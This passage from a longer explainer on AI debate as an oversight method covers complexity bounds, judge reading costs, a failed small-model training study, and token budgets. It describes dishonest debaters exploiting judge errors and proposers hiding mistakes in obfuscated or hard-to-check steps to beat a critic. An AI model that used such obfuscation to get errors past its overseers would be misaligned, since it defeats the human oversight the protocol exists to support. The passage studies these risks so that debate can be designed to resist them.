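Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the effort Bob needs as comparable to Alice's, but their bound leaves room for a very large difference. It is of the order of

q × 2³ᑫ × n × d² / η²

steps, each of which may consult a copy of Alice. Here q is the number of subclaims at each level, d the number of levels, n the length of the question in bits and η the size of the gain that Bob still lets Alice make. Take three subclaims, five levels and a stability of ρ = 2, which a two-to-one majority would satisfy. To guarantee that Alice answers at least 75% of questions correctly, the theorem needs η to be about 0.0008. The bound is then some 60 billion times n. A real estimator might need far less, since this is an upper limit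 that ignores constant factors.

The proof also gives no practical way to find this Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run that procedure, because it needs the answers the debate is meant to supply. The proof therefore shows only that a good estimator exists, and training would have to find it.

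### How little the judge has to read

These results put nearly all the work on the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate and its question that a judge must read to reach the correct verdict, and shows how small the judge's share of the work can be.

In their method, Alice again writes everything down. Any procedure the judge might use can be expressed as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes the output of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. In a circuit with m gates, the name takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all, or about 23 for a million gates.

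From this they proved that, for every problem that polynomial-length debates can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They put the practical figure at around 20 for a question of a million bits, but that is closer to a minimum, since a judge must read at least that many if every bit of the question can affect the answer. With a checking procedure of n³ gates, where n is the question's length, the judge would need to read 63 bits using the same method. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

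However, the count leaves out the debaters' work. With n³ gates, Alice would have to write down a billion billion values. The debaters in this model have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the result survives limits on that computation and whether it holds when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

A judge that reads so little checks only the gate Bob names. If that gate is sound, Alice wins, even if the next one is wrong. Arcadia's critic often began with a false objection. Under these rules, it would lose each of those debates because the judge would check only that objection, not because the judge had become suspicious of the critic.

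The judge must also be right about that place. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. It suggests juries with varied members as a remedy.

### The estimator protocol with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to test whether training finds a good Bob. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct.

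The prover and the estimator began as two copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. At the last level, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, and a majority of several checks decided. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per claim. The estimator was updated after every iteration and the prover after every fifth. This follows the theory, in which Bob (the estimator) should get several updates between updates to Alice (the prover) so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her.

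Training penalised the estimator by its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations.

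A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model shows why the rewards carried so little information. The prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's estimates stayed close to 0.5 at every level even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without giving reinforcement learning anything to learn from. They call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale, though they don't think their results refute the protocol. The experiment can't show that the failures are structural, because the one-billion-parameter prover was updated only every fifth iteration, at most 20 times in 100 iterations, and a penalty held it close to its starting point. Guan and Hou also list limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations, and they don't report final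 answer accuracy or results for their two trained baselines.

The design also differs from the theory. Guan and Hou checked the last claim several times to reflect the stability requirement. Repeated checks make the judge's answer less noisy, but they don't provide stability, which concerns how a claim depends on its subclaims. The estimator also learned from labels marking which subclaims were true, an advantage the protocol doesn't assume. It still failed to give reliable probabilities, which is a worrying sign for training it on the game's rewards alone, at least with models this small. The study did not test obfuscation, because learning failed before anyone had tried to hide an error.

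### What a shortage of tokens should do

Debaters in the 2026 experiments work with thousands of tokens, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. The theorems still suggest how the critic's budget should matter.

In the proofs about written-out arguments, the honest critic has enough computation to check every step. Suppose instead that a solution has 40 steps, one of them false, and the critic can check only 10 before it has to write. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the critic finds it 25% of the time. Otherwise it doesn't know where the error is, so its honesty doesn't help, and it can only report that it found nothing. A critic that has to attack, like Arcadia's, can guess one of the 30 unchecked steps, which raises its chance of being right to 27.5% but makes most of its objections wrong.

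If the proposer gets a larger budget and writes 80 steps while the critic can still check only 10, the chance of finding the error halves to 12.5%. A proposer that learns which steps are slowest to check could lower that chance further. Extra tokens for the proposer may therefore make a debate less reliable unless the critic's budget grows too. Wells and colleagues capped the solution and the critic's private check of it at the same 768 tokens.

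More tokens should help most with errors that a longer search would find. Both of Arcadia's published programs contain such errors, since a correct calculation on a small input would have exposed either one. More tokens would barely help in the factoring debate, where the search is hopeless at any realistic budget. A critic there could at best give a well-founded estimate that something is wrong, and the instructions in most of the 2026 experiments do not provide for such estimates. Arcadia's weak critique of the tree program made a sound general argument without a counterexample, and it did not convince the judge.

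Experimenters could test these predictions by planting errors in two sets of solutions. The first set would contain a false step that anyone can confirm by checking it, and the second would spread the error across claims that each take a lot of computation to check. The experimenters would then raise the critic's hidden reasoning budget while keeping the proposer's fixed. Detection should rise steadily in the first set and stay almost flat in the second. If it also rose in the second set, obfuscation would be a smaller obstacle at these budgets than predicted. Irving has said he hopes to see more debates with human participants and more datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. The second set would be harder to build, because the experimenters have to know where the error is while making sure a strong model can't find it.
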